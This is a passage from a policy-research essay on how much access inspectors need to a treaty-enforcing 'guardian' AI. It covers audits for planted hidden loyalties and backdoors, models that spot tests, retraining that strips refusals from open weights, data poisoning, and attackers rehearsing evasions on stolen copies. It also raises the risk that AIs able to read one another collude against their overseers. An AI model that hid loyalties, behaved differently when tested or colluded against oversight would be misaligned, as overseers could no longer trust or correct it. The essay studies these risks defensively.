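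*Natural Language Autoencoders* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that an AI auditor using this tool, with no access to the training data, found the hidden motive in 12% to 15% of its attempts. Without the tool, the auditor succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. An auditor can therefore find a hidden motive from the weights alone, though this one usually failed. The tool's descriptions also contain invented details, and those from a version that read a later stage of the model's processing did not mention reward models at all.

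Auditors who could search only the general text, where the planted documents were, did better than auditors who could search all the training data. The second group assumed that the problem lay in the later stages of training and mostly looked there. A party trying to capture a guardian project could therefore hand over everything it was asked for and still be harder to catch because there was so much to search, particularly if inspectors had only a few weeks.

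White-box access may also help inspectors judge whether their black-box test results are reliable. A guardian that recognised an invented dispute as a test could rule fairly on it and unfairly on real ones. Anthropic used the new tool to look for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested but did not say so. The signs appeared on 26% of the problems in a popular programming test, but in less than 1% of the ordinary conversations that users had agreed to share. The researchers consider these figures useful for comparing sets of tests, but do not claim that they measure how strongly the model suspects it is being tested.

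Commenters on the LessWrong post of *AuditBench* disagreed about how much its results count against white-box auditing. One thought they were a serious setback, because training the models to resist black-box questioning had weakened the white-box tools about as much. Another replied that the results count mainly against current tools, since researchers have explored only a small part of a very broad class of methods. Results from the natural language autoencoder give the second view some support, but they come from one model with one planted objective.

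To use such a tool, inspectors have to copy the guardian's weights and retrain the copies, which takes a lot of computing power. A rule that lets them look at the guardian's internal activity but not train anything on it would exclude the tool that has done best without data.

### What inspection can miss

Three other findings limit what inspectors can conclude from the data, the weights or the model's answers. Lamerton and Roger's black-box auditors mostly missed a loyalty that was visible in the training data, even when they knew whom the model favoured. But *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) reports that some poisoned training data survives inspection even by defenders who know how it was poisoned, and recommends adding white-box methods and audits of the finished model. Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions,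 some kinds of model can contain a backdoor that no feasible examination of the weights would reveal.

That proof covers models much simpler than a modern language model, so it does not show that anyone could do the same to a guardian. But the parties cannot assume that a good enough tool for reading weights must exist. They would also want evidence of how the weights were produced, for example from re-running parts of the training.

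A 2026 research agenda on secret loyalties argues that the threat is neglected but that researchers could make progress on it. It proposes five lines of work:

- building test models with loyalties that range from narrow to broad
- running existing detection methods on them
- finding out which ways of planting a loyalty are practical
- protecting the monitoring systems, which a saboteur could also compromise
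- detecting and removing a loyalty from a finished model without knowing what activates it

Researchers have so far built only fairly narrow examples. A model that decided for itself when and how to help its principal would be a harder test, and nobody knows whether current methods can produce one.

The agenda gives white-box auditors a fairly precise question: does the model treat one actor as having a special claim on its decisions, compared with similar actors? This is hard to tell apart from ordinary knowledge, since a model will naturally represent a large country differently from a small one. A guardian's inspectors would have an advantage because they could start with a short list of suspects. They could present the same dispute repeatedly with the founders' names swapped, and compare the rulings and the model's internal activity. This test would not cover loyalty to someone off the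 list, such as a supplier or an ambitious official.

### What a clean audit is worth

Suppose a party believes there is a 10% chance that somebody has captured the guardian. Its inspectors would detect a capture 37% of the time, about the rate of AuditBench's default auditor, and they never raise false alarms. If they find nothing, the party should still believe there is about a 6.5% chance of capture.

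Imagine 1,000 such projects. In 100 of them the guardian is captured, and the inspectors catch 37 and pass 63. They also pass the 900 sound guardians. Of the 963 guardians with a clean audit, 63 are captured, or 6.5%. In general, if *p* is the chance of capture before the audit and *d* is the detection rate, the chance of capture after a clean audit is

*p*(1 − *d*) / (*p*(1 − *d*) + 1 − *p*).

The table gives the result for this party and for a more suspicious one that starts at 50%.

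| Detection rate | Chance of capture after a clean audit, starting from 10% | Starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 22% (AuditBench's average on its hardest group of models) | 8.0% | 43.8% |
| 37% (its default auditor) | 6.5% | 38.7% |
| 50% (a little below its best tools) | 5.3% | 33.3% |
| 90% | 1.1% | 9.1% |
| 99% | 0.1% | 1.0% |

At the detection rates in AuditBench, a clean audit is weak evidence against capture. Replacing the default auditor with one that finds half of all captures lowers the first party's estimated probability of capture by only 1.2 percentage points. The suspicious party's estimate would fall to 1% only if the auditor found 99% of captures, so rivals who read the same audit report could reasonably disagree about whether to launch.

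Nobody knows what detection rate to expect when auditing a guardian. A state's inspectors would have more time and better tools than a small AI model has in a single run. But the saboteur might also be a state, with far more skill than the researchers who built these test models, and might have AI systems to help.

The formula also assumes, too optimistically, that a sound guardian always passes. Treutlein and colleagues' human auditor saw warning signs in the two harmless models as well, though he or she put the probability that each was a saboteur below 50%. Suppose the inspectors detect half of all captures but also raise a false alarm over 20% of sound guardians. Among the 1,000 projects, they would raise 50 correct alarms and 180 false ones, so only about 22% of alarms would be correct. An access regime therefore needs a procedure for following up alarms, probably with deeper access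 than the routine audit had. Otherwise the parties will abandon sound guardians or learn to ignore the inspectors.

Repeating the audit could raise the detection rate. If five audits each caught 37% of captures independently, all five would miss a capture only about 10% of the time (0.63^5). Five clean audits would then lower the party's estimate of the probability of capture to 1.1%.

But audits are not independent, because the next audit is likely to miss whatever the last one missed. AuditBench's default auditor found one behaviour, a strong concern for animal welfare, in 60 of 64 runs, but found the scepticism about regulation in only 1 of 16. Suppose that half of all possible loyalties are easy to detect, with a 70% chance of detection in each audit, and half are hard, with a 4% chance. The average chance of detection is still 37%, but after five clean audits the chance of capture is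 4.3% instead of 1.1%, because a hard loyalty has an 82% chance of getting through all five.

Repeating an audit still helps somewhat. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, single auditors tended to fixate on their first ideas, and pooling the findings of many parallel runs raised the success rate from 13% to 42%. Four runs would have been enough to reach about 43% if they were fully independent and someone could reliably pick out the right answer.

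Varying the tools is more promising, because auditors with different tools can miss different things. The AuditBench auditor that read summaries of another program's conversations did slightly worse overall than the default. But it found excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for the default, while it scored 37 on animal welfare, compared with the default's 60. If the founders have their own inspection teams, the teams could use different tools and exchange results only at the end. They should also keep some tests secret from the builders, because a saboteur who knew every test in advance could keep adjusting the guardian until it passed them all.

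## What each disclosure would spread

Almost any disclosure that would help an inspector could also help someone with worse intentions. How much it helps them depends on what they lack. A terrorist group may have a few rented computers and no experts, while a rival state may have huge datacentres and thousands of engineers but lack one good method.

### The specification and the training data

Publishing the specification would give away very little capability. A rule against enriching uranium beyond 20% does not help anyone enrich it. But to enforce a ban on biological weapons, the guardian has to learn which experiments count as preparing one, and a precise list of these, with reasons, might help an attacker. Transcripts of difficult cases could contain similar material. The parties could publish the rules and show the sensitive material only to inspectors. They could not undo publication,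 but they would have little reason to want to withdraw the rules.

Most training data is ordinary, publicly available text. The dangerous part is the small share that experts wrote or selected. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) expect good data to be a major obstacle for anyone retraining a model for harm, and suggest that gathering it could cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars. The documents on weapons-related biology in their own tests came from a larger research collection that cost more than $200,000 to produce. The computing for such retraining can cost under $100, so leaked expert data would help groups with little computing power more than anything else on this list except the weights of a small model.

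A developer who filters dangerous documents out of the training data ends up with a file of just those documents. O'Brien and colleagues published their models and code but not that file. A guardian's inspectors would want to see it, because a party could use the filter to secretly remove something else, such as images of its own terrain.

Even companies that publish weights rarely publish the training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the recipe for its training data, though it also describes a Swiss consortium that released weights, data and code together. The usual commercial practice is therefore almost the opposite of what would suit a guardian, because it releases the weights, which are the most dangerous item, and withholds the data, which has helped auditors most.

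### Code and algorithms

Training code and methods help people build a powerful system, and they are more useful to those with more computing power. If the project found a method that gets the same result with a tenth of the computing, a state with a tenth of the project's chips could train a system equal to the guardian, but a university with a hundred-thousandth of them would still have far too few. A leak of algorithms therefore mainly helps rival powers and large companies, the actors a guardian would most need to police.

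Nobody can take back a leaked method, though it becomes less valuable as others find the same method or a better one. The parties could publish the routine code and restrict access to the parts that make training unusually efficient. Someone from each party would still have to read the restricted parts, because a saboteur would prefer to hide a change there.

### Why nobody can take weights back

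Weights pass on the finished capability to anyone with enough computing power to run them.

Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, describe publishing weights as a one-directional step. A developer can open a closed model later, but cannot close an open one, because nobody can find and delete every copy. The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, ban users, repair weaknesses and withdraw the model. All of this depends on controlling access, as the UK's AI Security Institute points out in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

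The safeguards inside the model do not last either. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but this mostly changes how a model responds and leaves its knowledge in place. Someone who holds the weights can continue the training and reward the model for complying. Tse and colleagues report that a few examples can be enough, and that even retraining on harmless data can weaken safeguards by accident. A guardian would also be trained to follow the treaty, so a thief could try to undo that training and keep the guardian's skills.

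Running and retraining the largest models takes a lot of computing power, so states and big companies would benefit first from a leak. But one well-equipped team can strip out the safeguards and publish the result for everyone else. The hardware needed for a given level of performance also shrinks over time. According to *Open-weight models*, a running list of findings from the research organisation Epoch AI, models that fit on consumer hardware match the performance of frontier AI within a year. These are newer, smaller models, so stolen weights would not become easier to run.

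### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

Before releasing the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out the worst someone could do with it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an attacker with skilled staff and at least a million dollars for computing, who could retrain the model but not build a comparable one from scratch. They then retrained the model as such an attacker would.

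Researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and its general ability hardly changed. They then trained it further in biology, using a web browser and expert material, and in cybersecurity, using 264 puzzles from hacking competitions.

Wallace and colleagues compared the results with those of o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" level of danger. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in making known biological threats. The retrained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's biology tests and did worse on the others. On four tests run with the non-profit SecureBio, the two were about equal. In cybersecurity, the extra training made little difference. No version of gpt-oss outscored o3, and no model completed a simulated network attack without hints. Wallace and colleagues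 blame general weaknesses, such as poor time management and giving up too early, more than a lack of hacking knowledge.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) adds that on most of the biology tests, at least one other open-weight model already scored at or near the same level. OpenAI went ahead with the release.

The method is still useful, but the reassuring result is out of date. gpt-oss-120b scores about 141 and o3 about 147 on an index that Epoch AI compiles from many tests. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, scores about 152. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that another open-weight model, GLM-5.3, could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each.

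### The case for open release

Defenders of open weights ask about a release's marginal risk, which is how much it adds to what people can already do. For gpt-oss, this risk was small. Wallace and colleagues may even have overstated it, because they did not give the competing open models comparable retraining.

Defenders of open weights also think proprietary AI is more dangerous. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, quotes the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who thought the near-term dangers of proprietary AI controlling what people see were considerably greater than those of any imagined catastrophe from open models. Open weights let outsiders check a developer's claims and let security teams run a model on their own machines. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, used one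 to help defend itself during a breach involving OpenAI. Hugging Face's chief, Clem Delangue, argues that systems which stop one attack can stop millions more. A critic, Papadatos, calls this overstated, because a criminal group can change tactics within a week, faster than a hospital can.

Tse and colleagues find no substantial evidence that open release makes a loss of control over AI more likely. Z.AI, one of the two organisations behind their framework, makes the open-weight GLM models and so has an interest in the question. But Tse and colleagues concede that most current tests don't systematically compare a model with what is already available, and that small increases in risk can add up, as Wallace and colleagues also warn. If each release may be slightly more dangerous than the last, a series of individually acceptable releases can reach any level of danger.

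The argument from marginal risk is fairly strong for most present models, but it does not apply to a new guardian, which would have to be more capable than the AI systems of the parties it polices. Nothing comparable would be available when its weights were new, so the marginal risk of publishing them would nearly equal the total risk.

Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages. It first let vetted security partners test the model, then offered wider access through its own servers, and finally released the weights. A guardian project could copy the early stages and stop before releasing the weights.

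### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Retraining can easily restore knowledge that a model has merely learned to withhold, so O'Brien and colleagues tested whether a model that had never learned such knowledge would be harder to misuse. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), on 550 billion tokens, or pieces of words. To filter the training data, they flagged any document that contained at least two terms from a list of suspicious ones. In some versions, a small AI model then checked the flagged documents and returned the harmless ones to the training data. The strictest filter removed 8.4% of the documents from the main stage of training. Filtering with the second check used less than 1% of the total computing.

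The filtered models did much worse on questions about weapons-related biology and showed no measurable loss elsewhere. They resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out. Safeguards added after training are usually defeated within several hundred steps. But filtering did not stop a model from using dangerous information supplied to it. Adding another safeguard helped, though none of the defences withstood retraining combined with supplied documents.

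*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) is less encouraging about the cost of reversing a filter. It calculates that someone who already had suitable data could reverse the *Deep Ignorance* filter with less than $100 of computing. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues also removed viral proteins from the training data of models that learn from protein sequences instead of words. This filter had more effect on larger models, which also cost more to retrain. But even for the largest model, with 3 billion parameters, about $80 of computing restored the lost performance.

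Glarou and Jaggi (2026) went further than filtering in *DETER* by repeatedly pushing the model away from the unwanted knowledge during training. At 1 billion parameters, undoing this took over 20 times as much retraining text as undoing a filter alone. Nobody has shown that the same factor applies to a $100 job, but if it did, the cost would rise to about $2,000, which might deter a hobbyist but not a state.

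A guardian that polices biological weapons needs to be able to recognise them. The project could train it on filtered data and keep the dangerous reference works in a separate, locked library for it to consult, since models trained this way can still use documents they are given later. Stolen weights would then be less useful without the library. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) suggests another option for commercial models, which is to give the public a filtered version and trusted users a full one. This would make a guardian harder to inspect, because the two versions would have different weights and a clean audit of the filtered one would not show that the full one was sound.

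Filtering is also more effective for broad domains of knowledge than for narrower behaviours, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). A guardian's skill at hacking or military planning would draw on much ordinary text about software and the world, and the project could not remove all of it and still have a useful guardian.

### How long secrecy lasts

Keeping weights secret is worth less if outsiders will soon build something as good. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how long open-weight models took to reach scores that closed models had already achieved. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. Epoch AI put the average lag in early 2026 at four months.

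The lag in hacking skills appears somewhat longer. AISI put it at 4 to 7 months in July 2026, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found little change by October. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, estimated in April that the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro was about 8 months behind overall. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 on private ones, which developers cannot train their models to pass.

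Three to eight months is a reasonable summary of how far open models lag, but companies use models internally before releasing them, so outsiders are further behind the true frontier than these figures suggest. Open models also may not match the latest jump in capability as quickly as they matched earlier ones. In July, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) still placed Kimi K3 significantly below the most recent frontier models on hacking.

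If the length of task that the best closed models can handle doubles every *D* months, a lead of *L* months lets them handle tasks 2^(*L*/*D*) times as long as open models can. In September, Mozilla estimated that open models lagged by 4.4 months and that the doubling time was 5.5 months, which gives a factor of 1.74. At that pace, a guardian would need a lead of about 18 months to handle tasks ten times as long as any outsider's AI could. None of these estimates puts closed developers that far ahead of open ones.

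So as long as anyone with enough chips can keep training, secrecy delays others by only months. AISI treats those months as time for defenders to prepare. The short lag also makes it harder to justify hiding old versions of the guardian. If the guardian is a year ahead of the best closed models, and open models are four months behind those, publishing a version 16 months after its completion would add little to what outsiders could do. It would also let them inspect that version with newer tools. The main remaining danger would be revealing flaws that the current version still has.

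This changes if the guardian enforces a limit on how powerful an AI others may train. Outsiders then stop catching up, and a leak becomes the easiest way to obtain a system as powerful as the guardian. The incentive to steal its weights therefore grows as it enforces the limit more effectively.

### What it takes to guard the weights

Nevo, Lahav and colleagues (2024), in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report for the research institute RAND, define five security levels by the strongest attacker that each would probably stop:

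1. amateurs
2. professionals making opportunistic attempts
3. criminal syndicates and insiders
4. routine operations by leading state hacking agencies
5. top-priority operations by the most capable states

The fifth level requires completely isolated networks for work on the weights, physical limits on how fast data can leave, and special hardware that lets people use a model without letting them copy it. RAND judged in 2024 that no AI company could yet reach this level and that doing so would require government help. *AI Integrity* describes adoption of such protections as incomplete.

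A guardian would need the fifth level, since every major power left out of the project would have a strong reason to steal it. The founders' rights make this harder, because the defences are meant to keep states out and several states would have staff inside. If each founder insisted on holding a copy, thieves would also have more places to try. Suppose each site has a 1% chance of a successful theft per year, independently of the others. Over ten years, the chance of at least one theft is about 10% with one site and about 39% with five. Letting inspectors visit the weights instead of sending them copies avoids most of that increase.

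### Learning from a model's answers

Query access is the only kind of disclosure that a project can properly withdraw. The project can log every question, refuse some of them and close an account. But it cannot recall the answers, which others can use to train another model.

In this technique, called distillation, a developer puts many questions to a strong model, collects the answers, and trains a second model to reproduce them. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek reports training smaller models on about 800,000 examples, most produced with its R1 model. One with 32 billion parameters solved 72.6% of the problems in a mathematics competition, compared with 47.0% for a similar model that had learned by trial and error. Far fewer examples can be enough if the second model is already good. In *s1* (2025), Muennighoff and colleagues used only 1,000 worked solutions to make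 an open model much better at competition mathematics.

Distillation therefore mainly helps developers who already have a strong model and some computing power. It may also help explain why open models lag the frontier by only a short time. In an April 2026 newsletter, Epoch AI asked whether Chinese and open-model companies could keep up partly through distillation.

How much a guardian gives away depends on what it returns. A ruling of "violation" or "no violation" carries at most one bit. Ten thousand rulings carry at most 1,250 bytes, about as much as 200 words of plain text. A ruling with reasons reveals far more of the guardian's skill, but inspectors need the reasons to tell whether the guardian ruled fairly or got the right answer by luck. The project could give the public short rulings on test cases and give full explanations only to inspectors whose use of the guardian it records.

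### A copy as a rival

A guardian must be able to outmatch the parties it polices and their AI systems, and a copy would have the same abilities. Anyone who managed to retrain the copy to ignore the treaty would have a potential rival to the guardian, and the project would have paid for most of its development.

This applies to the founders too, because a founder with its own copy of the weights could retrain them in secret and prepare to leave the agreement. The others would suspect this and might do the same, which would bring back the commitment problem that the guardian was meant to solve. Sharing weights among founders is safer than publishing them, but still a large concession.

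The best reply is that a guardian already in operation could police copies of itself. It would be as clever as any copy and have more computing power, more weapons and a legal right to act. If it ran on 100,000 chips and a copy ran on 1,000, the copy could do only about a hundredth as much work. Datacentres are also hard to hide because they use a lot of electricity.

The reply is convincing for a small group that steals the weights after launch and needs a large datacentre to run them. It is weaker for a nuclear-armed state, which might refuse to let the guardian into its datacentres. It also fails if the treaty gives the guardian no authority over AI, for example because it covers only missiles. And superior numbers may not help if the copy's owner needs to succeed only once, for example by releasing a pathogen.

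Timing is a harder problem, because inspectors need the most access to the weights before launch, when no guardian is in force to police anything. A leak then could put a rival into service first. The parties should therefore protect the weights most strictly before launch, even though that slows the most important inspection.

Finally, a captured guardian might ignore the copy belonging to the party it secretly served, so the founders cannot rely on the guardian to police every copy until they have ruled out capture.

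## What outsiders could do to the guardian with what they learn

A state or criminal group could defeat the guardian by making it overlook a violation, misread one or rule that one is lawful, and would not need to build a rival to it. This does not require the builders to have planted a hidden loyalty in the guardian. A founder that wanted to cheat could use the same methods, probably with better information than an outsider has.

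### Four routes to subversion

Anyone who holds the guardian's weights can test attacks on a private copy. Suppose a smuggler can think of many ways to disguise a shipment, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of fooling the guardian, and the real guardian reports 1% of failed attempts. If he experiments on the real guardian, he has only about a 9% chance of finding a disguise that works before it reports him. With a copy, he can keep trying until he finds one, without being reported, and then use it on the real guardian. An old version of the weights or unlimited anonymous querying would also help him.

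An evasion that succeeds on the first attempt would suggest that the attacker had rehearsed it. The project could also train a few private variants of the guardian and look for inputs that fool the main version but not the variants. This would miss some attacks, because an input that fools one model often fools similar ones.

A published specification lets people look for conduct that harms the other parties without breaking any rule. If a treaty limits missiles with a range over 500 km, a state can build hundreds with a range of 490 km. It can do this without deceiving the guardian, which will correctly rule that the missiles are lawful. The warning signs would be activity that falls just outside a definition and a series of oddly specific requests for advance rulings. The parties can't prevent this by hiding the rules, since they need to know them to obey them. They can amend the text,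 but the state that benefits from the gap may be able to veto the change.

People can also use detection thresholds, inspection schedules, maps of sensor coverage and detailed test results to work out where enforcement is weak. Training data could help them too. If it contained few winter images of a mountain range, a smuggler could work out when and where to travel. If people are using such knowledge, readings will cluster just under a threshold, and random checks in supposedly quiet places will find more violations than the project expected. A project that makes no random checks might never notice, because its records do not contain the violations it missed.

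Finally, an outsider can contribute tainted data or code. This depends more on who may add to the project than on who may read it, but a published list of data sources would show an attacker which websites to alter. Hershkovitz (2026) points out in *Data Poisoning Primer* that an attacker may not need to break in, only to leave corrupted material where developers are likely to collect it. One of his examples is the Pravda Network, a Russian-linked operation that got manipulated content into several language editions of Wikipedia. He considers detection weak and recommends recording where data came from and how it entered the system.

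With such records, the project could look for training items of unknown origin. It could also retrain a small test model without one contributor's material and see whether its rulings change. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a rough research note, likewise recommends that developers keep tamper-proof records of all training data. It adds that they may need to limit who knows how their filters and audits work, so that an attacker cannot practise against them.

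### Kerckhoffs's principle

Security engineers distrust defences that depend on secrecy. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs published six rules for military ciphers, one of which was that a cipher should not need to be secret and should cause no trouble if it fell into enemy hands. The modern version, Kerckhoffs's principle, is that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows everything about it except the key.

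This works for ciphers because a key is short, random and easy to replace. If spies steal one, the army chooses another and keeps its machines. A secret design is much harder to protect, because many people have to know it, and replacing it can take years. Publishing the design also lets specialists everywhere try to break it before anyone relies on it.

It is doubtful how far the principle applies to a guardian. When somebody reports a flaw in ordinary software, an engineer can usually find the faulty lines, change them and test the result. A flaw in learned weights may not be in any one place. A tendency to misread certain images could depend on millions of numbers that the guardian also needs for other tasks. The project could retrain the guardian on corrected examples, but it would struggle to show that the guardian no longer misread similar images or that the retraining had broken nothing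 else. Hershkovitz calls the existing methods for repairing a poisoned model immature and costly. Publishing a flaw in the weights may therefore mostly help attackers, since defenders have less chance of fixing it before it is exploited than they would with a flaw in code.

It is also unclear what the guardian's key would be. The weights would be a bad key because they are enormous, every datacentre that runs the guardian has to hold them, and replacing them requires a new training run and new inspections. The new weights might well have the same weaknesses if the project trained them the same way.

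The project can create something like a key by making some of the guardian's choices random. Suppose the guardian opens every shipment of centrifuge parts over 500 kg. A state that knows this and needs 9,800 kg can send 20 shipments of 490 kg, and the guardian will open none of them. If the guardian also opens each smaller shipment with 5% probability, it has a 64% chance of opening at least one of the 20 (1 − 0.95^20). The state may know the rate, the code and even the model's weights, but it won't know which shipments the guardian will open.

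Random checks work well here because opening a crate is enough to show what it contains. They help less when the guardian has to use judgement, for example to decide whether a laboratory is making vaccines or weapons. If the laboratory knows how to exploit a flaw in that judgement, more visits won't help, because the guardian can make the same mistake each time.

Kerckhoffs's principle is a rule for designers and doesn't require anyone to publish. Governments design many military ciphers to survive exposure but still keep them secret. A guardian project could likewise give a team of attackers everything except the random choices, refuse to launch until the team's attacks fail, and keep the weights secret afterwards. The test would be worth doing even if the project never meant to publish anything, because the most capable states might steal the weights.

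### The xz Utils backdoor

An attacker used open contribution to get a backdoor into xz Utils, a free compression program that most versions of Linux include. Somebody using the name Jia Tan began contributing in 2021. Other accounts, probably fake, pressed the lead maintainer to share control of the project, and Jia Tan eventually got a share. In February 2024 Jia Tan added the backdoor, which could have given the attacker remote access to a vast number of servers.

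Andres Freund, a developer at Microsoft, discovered the backdoor because logins on a test system had become slow. Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, measured about 0.8 seconds for a login that had previously taken 0.3. He traced the delay to xz and published his findings on 29 March. By then another developer had isolated the injected code, and a third had written a script to help people check their machines. Linux distributors quickly went back to older versions, and few had put the affected versions into a stable release.

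Openness let the attacker in and also let an engineer with no connection to xz investigate and raise the alarm. Nobody caught the backdoor by reviewing the public code. Freund found that part of it was only in the packaged release files, not in the public repository, where a reviewer would normally look. Reviewing a guardian's published code and data would have the same limitation without separate evidence for the origin claim.

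The guardian's inspectors might not get a clue like the slow login, either. Tainted training data changes the values of the weights, but not how many there are or how much arithmetic the machines do with them, so a guardian that had learned to favour one state would run as fast as one that hadn't.

Replying on the same mailing list, Liguori (2024) warned against trusting even older xz releases from the project's site. He thought the attacker clearly had the signing key, which developers use to prove that a release is theirs. If so, a stranger had volunteered for long enough to obtain the one thing Kerckhoffs would have kept secret. To avoid this, a guardian project can let many people read its code but accept changes only from identified staff, with reviewers from rival parties approving each one.

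### Who gains when AI can read the code

AI systems can now do much of the work that Freund did by hand, and attackers can use them too. Otto (2026), a reporter with no coding experience, describes in *I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before* how he found a critical flaw in six hours with two free AI models. The flaw was in a plugin that more than 40,000 websites used.

Readable code can also expose flaws that its developers have already fixed, which is how GLM-5.3 could produce attacks on Firefox before users received the update. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that, because AI agents can do this, keeping a flaw quiet while preparing a release is less useful to developers. *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (Bressers, 2026) discusses fixes that are in a project's main code but not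 in the version people run. Finding these used to be very hard and is now very easy.

Defenders have had successes too. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked, private reports for six open projects. Cybersecurity Dive reports that finalists from a competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, found 83 flaws in more than 30 commercial and open projects, and later found and patched others.

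The best count, for the first half of 2026, comes from the security firm VulnCheck, which identified 1,061 flaws that people had found with AI, according to CyberScoop's *AI-assisted security tools are finding more bugs* (2026). Attackers exploited 14 of them, or 1.3%, about the same rate as for all flaws. This is mildly reassuring, but several of the main bug-hunting tools came out only in April or May. The count also leaves out flaws that attackers found with AI and kept to themselves, which would worry a guardian's defenders most.

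VulnCheck also found that the median time from disclosure to the first confirmed attack fell from 120 days to 80. The Decoder's *AI finds plenty of security flaws* adds that attackers hit about 23% of the exploited flaws on or before the day of disclosure, so defenders had no head start on these.

Reports from the autumn are more worrying. Slashdot's *Will AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Lead to Better Funding for Critical Open Source Projects?* (2026) quotes a Politico article in which authorities blame a wave of outages on AI tools that find flaws in existing code. An executive at Palo Alto Networks, which sells security products, told Politico that the company was seeing roughly ten times as many incidents as four months earlier. *European Union hit by 'AI-generated' cyber attack* (Cameron, 2026) reports that the European Commission took down several applications after detecting a campaign in October,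 though the Commission gave no details of the software involved.

Attackers therefore had no clear advantage up to June and may have gained one since. The later evidence comes from interviews and individual incidents, and none of these figures compares readable code with closed code. Most of the strain seems to be in checking and repair. Volunteers who maintain open projects told Politico that they could not keep up, partly because some AI reports are false or exaggerated. *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) describes a similar warning that AI coding tools create more work for maintainers, who often lack reliable funding.

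A guardian project would have paid staff, strong AI of its own and control over every machine that runs its code. It could check findings promptly and install a fix everywhere within hours, so it would probably gain more from letting outsiders read its code than a volunteer project does. This reasoning does not apply to the weights, because the project might be unable to fix a flaw in them even after learning of it.

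### What the parties gain from a readable guardian

Parties that can predict enforcement are easier to deter. Suppose a state gains 10 if it cheats successfully and loses 30 if the guardian catches it. On average, the state loses by cheating whenever its chance of getting caught is above 25%. The random checks on small shipments give a 64% chance, well above that threshold, but they will deter only a state that knows about them. Clear rules also help parties avoid breaking one by accident.

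Game theorists have found another benefit of being readable. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) uses a version where each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player loses 1. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so both defect and get 0.

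Now suppose each player submits a program to play for them, and each program can read the other's code before choosing. One such program cooperates if the other is identical to it and defects otherwise. If both players submit this program, both get 2. A player who switches to any other program will face defection and get at most 0, so neither has a reason to switch. The game theorist Moshe Tennenholtz named this kind of result a program equilibrium in 2004, though *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) traces the program back to a 1984 paper by McAfee.

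Requiring identical code is fragile, because adding an irrelevant comment to one copy is enough to make the other defect, as *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) notes. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) solves this with programs that look for mathematical proofs about each other's behaviour. Such a program can cooperate with one written quite differently, and it never cooperates with one that defects.

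Such a program satisfies Kerckhoffs's principle, because an opponent who knows every line of it still cannot exploit it. But it is safe only because it can also examine the opponent. When Duclaux and colleagues adapted a program of this type to work with partial information, it lost its guarantee against exploitation. Similarly, more openness may be safe for a guardian that can see clearly what the parties are doing.

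Duclaux and colleagues also measured how much transparency programs need to cooperate. They varied how much of the uncertainty about an opponent's identity each of eight simple programs could remove, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). In one set of tests, programs cooperated only if they were at least 80% confident that the opponent was of a suitable type. Every equilibrium was mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47, but at 0.48 full cooperation became possible and every simulated population reached it. Programs that required certainty needed full transparency to cooperate. If anything similar holds for treaties, a small extra disclosure could achieve nothing or make the whole agreement possible, depending on how suspicious the parties are.

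They also proved that transparency adds nothing if both players can change what their programs do without changing what the other sees. A project that published its specification but could secretly replace the weights would offer this kind of transparency.

These programs are a few lines long, and nobody can yet prove comparable statements about a large neural network. Duclaux and colleagues are more worried than pleased by their result, because AI systems that can read one another might cooperate against the people overseeing them. If one party's AI could examine the guardian in full, it and the guardian might secretly reach an agreement.

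### Publishing rules but not thresholds

The guardian project should therefore publish its rules, the penalties and the overall chance of detection, but keep its thresholds, schedules and random choices secret. Duclaux and colleagues similarly argue that testing a program deters bad behaviour only if the program cannot tell the tests from real use. This suggests that a state that knows exactly which conduct the guardian examines can behave well there and cheat elsewhere.

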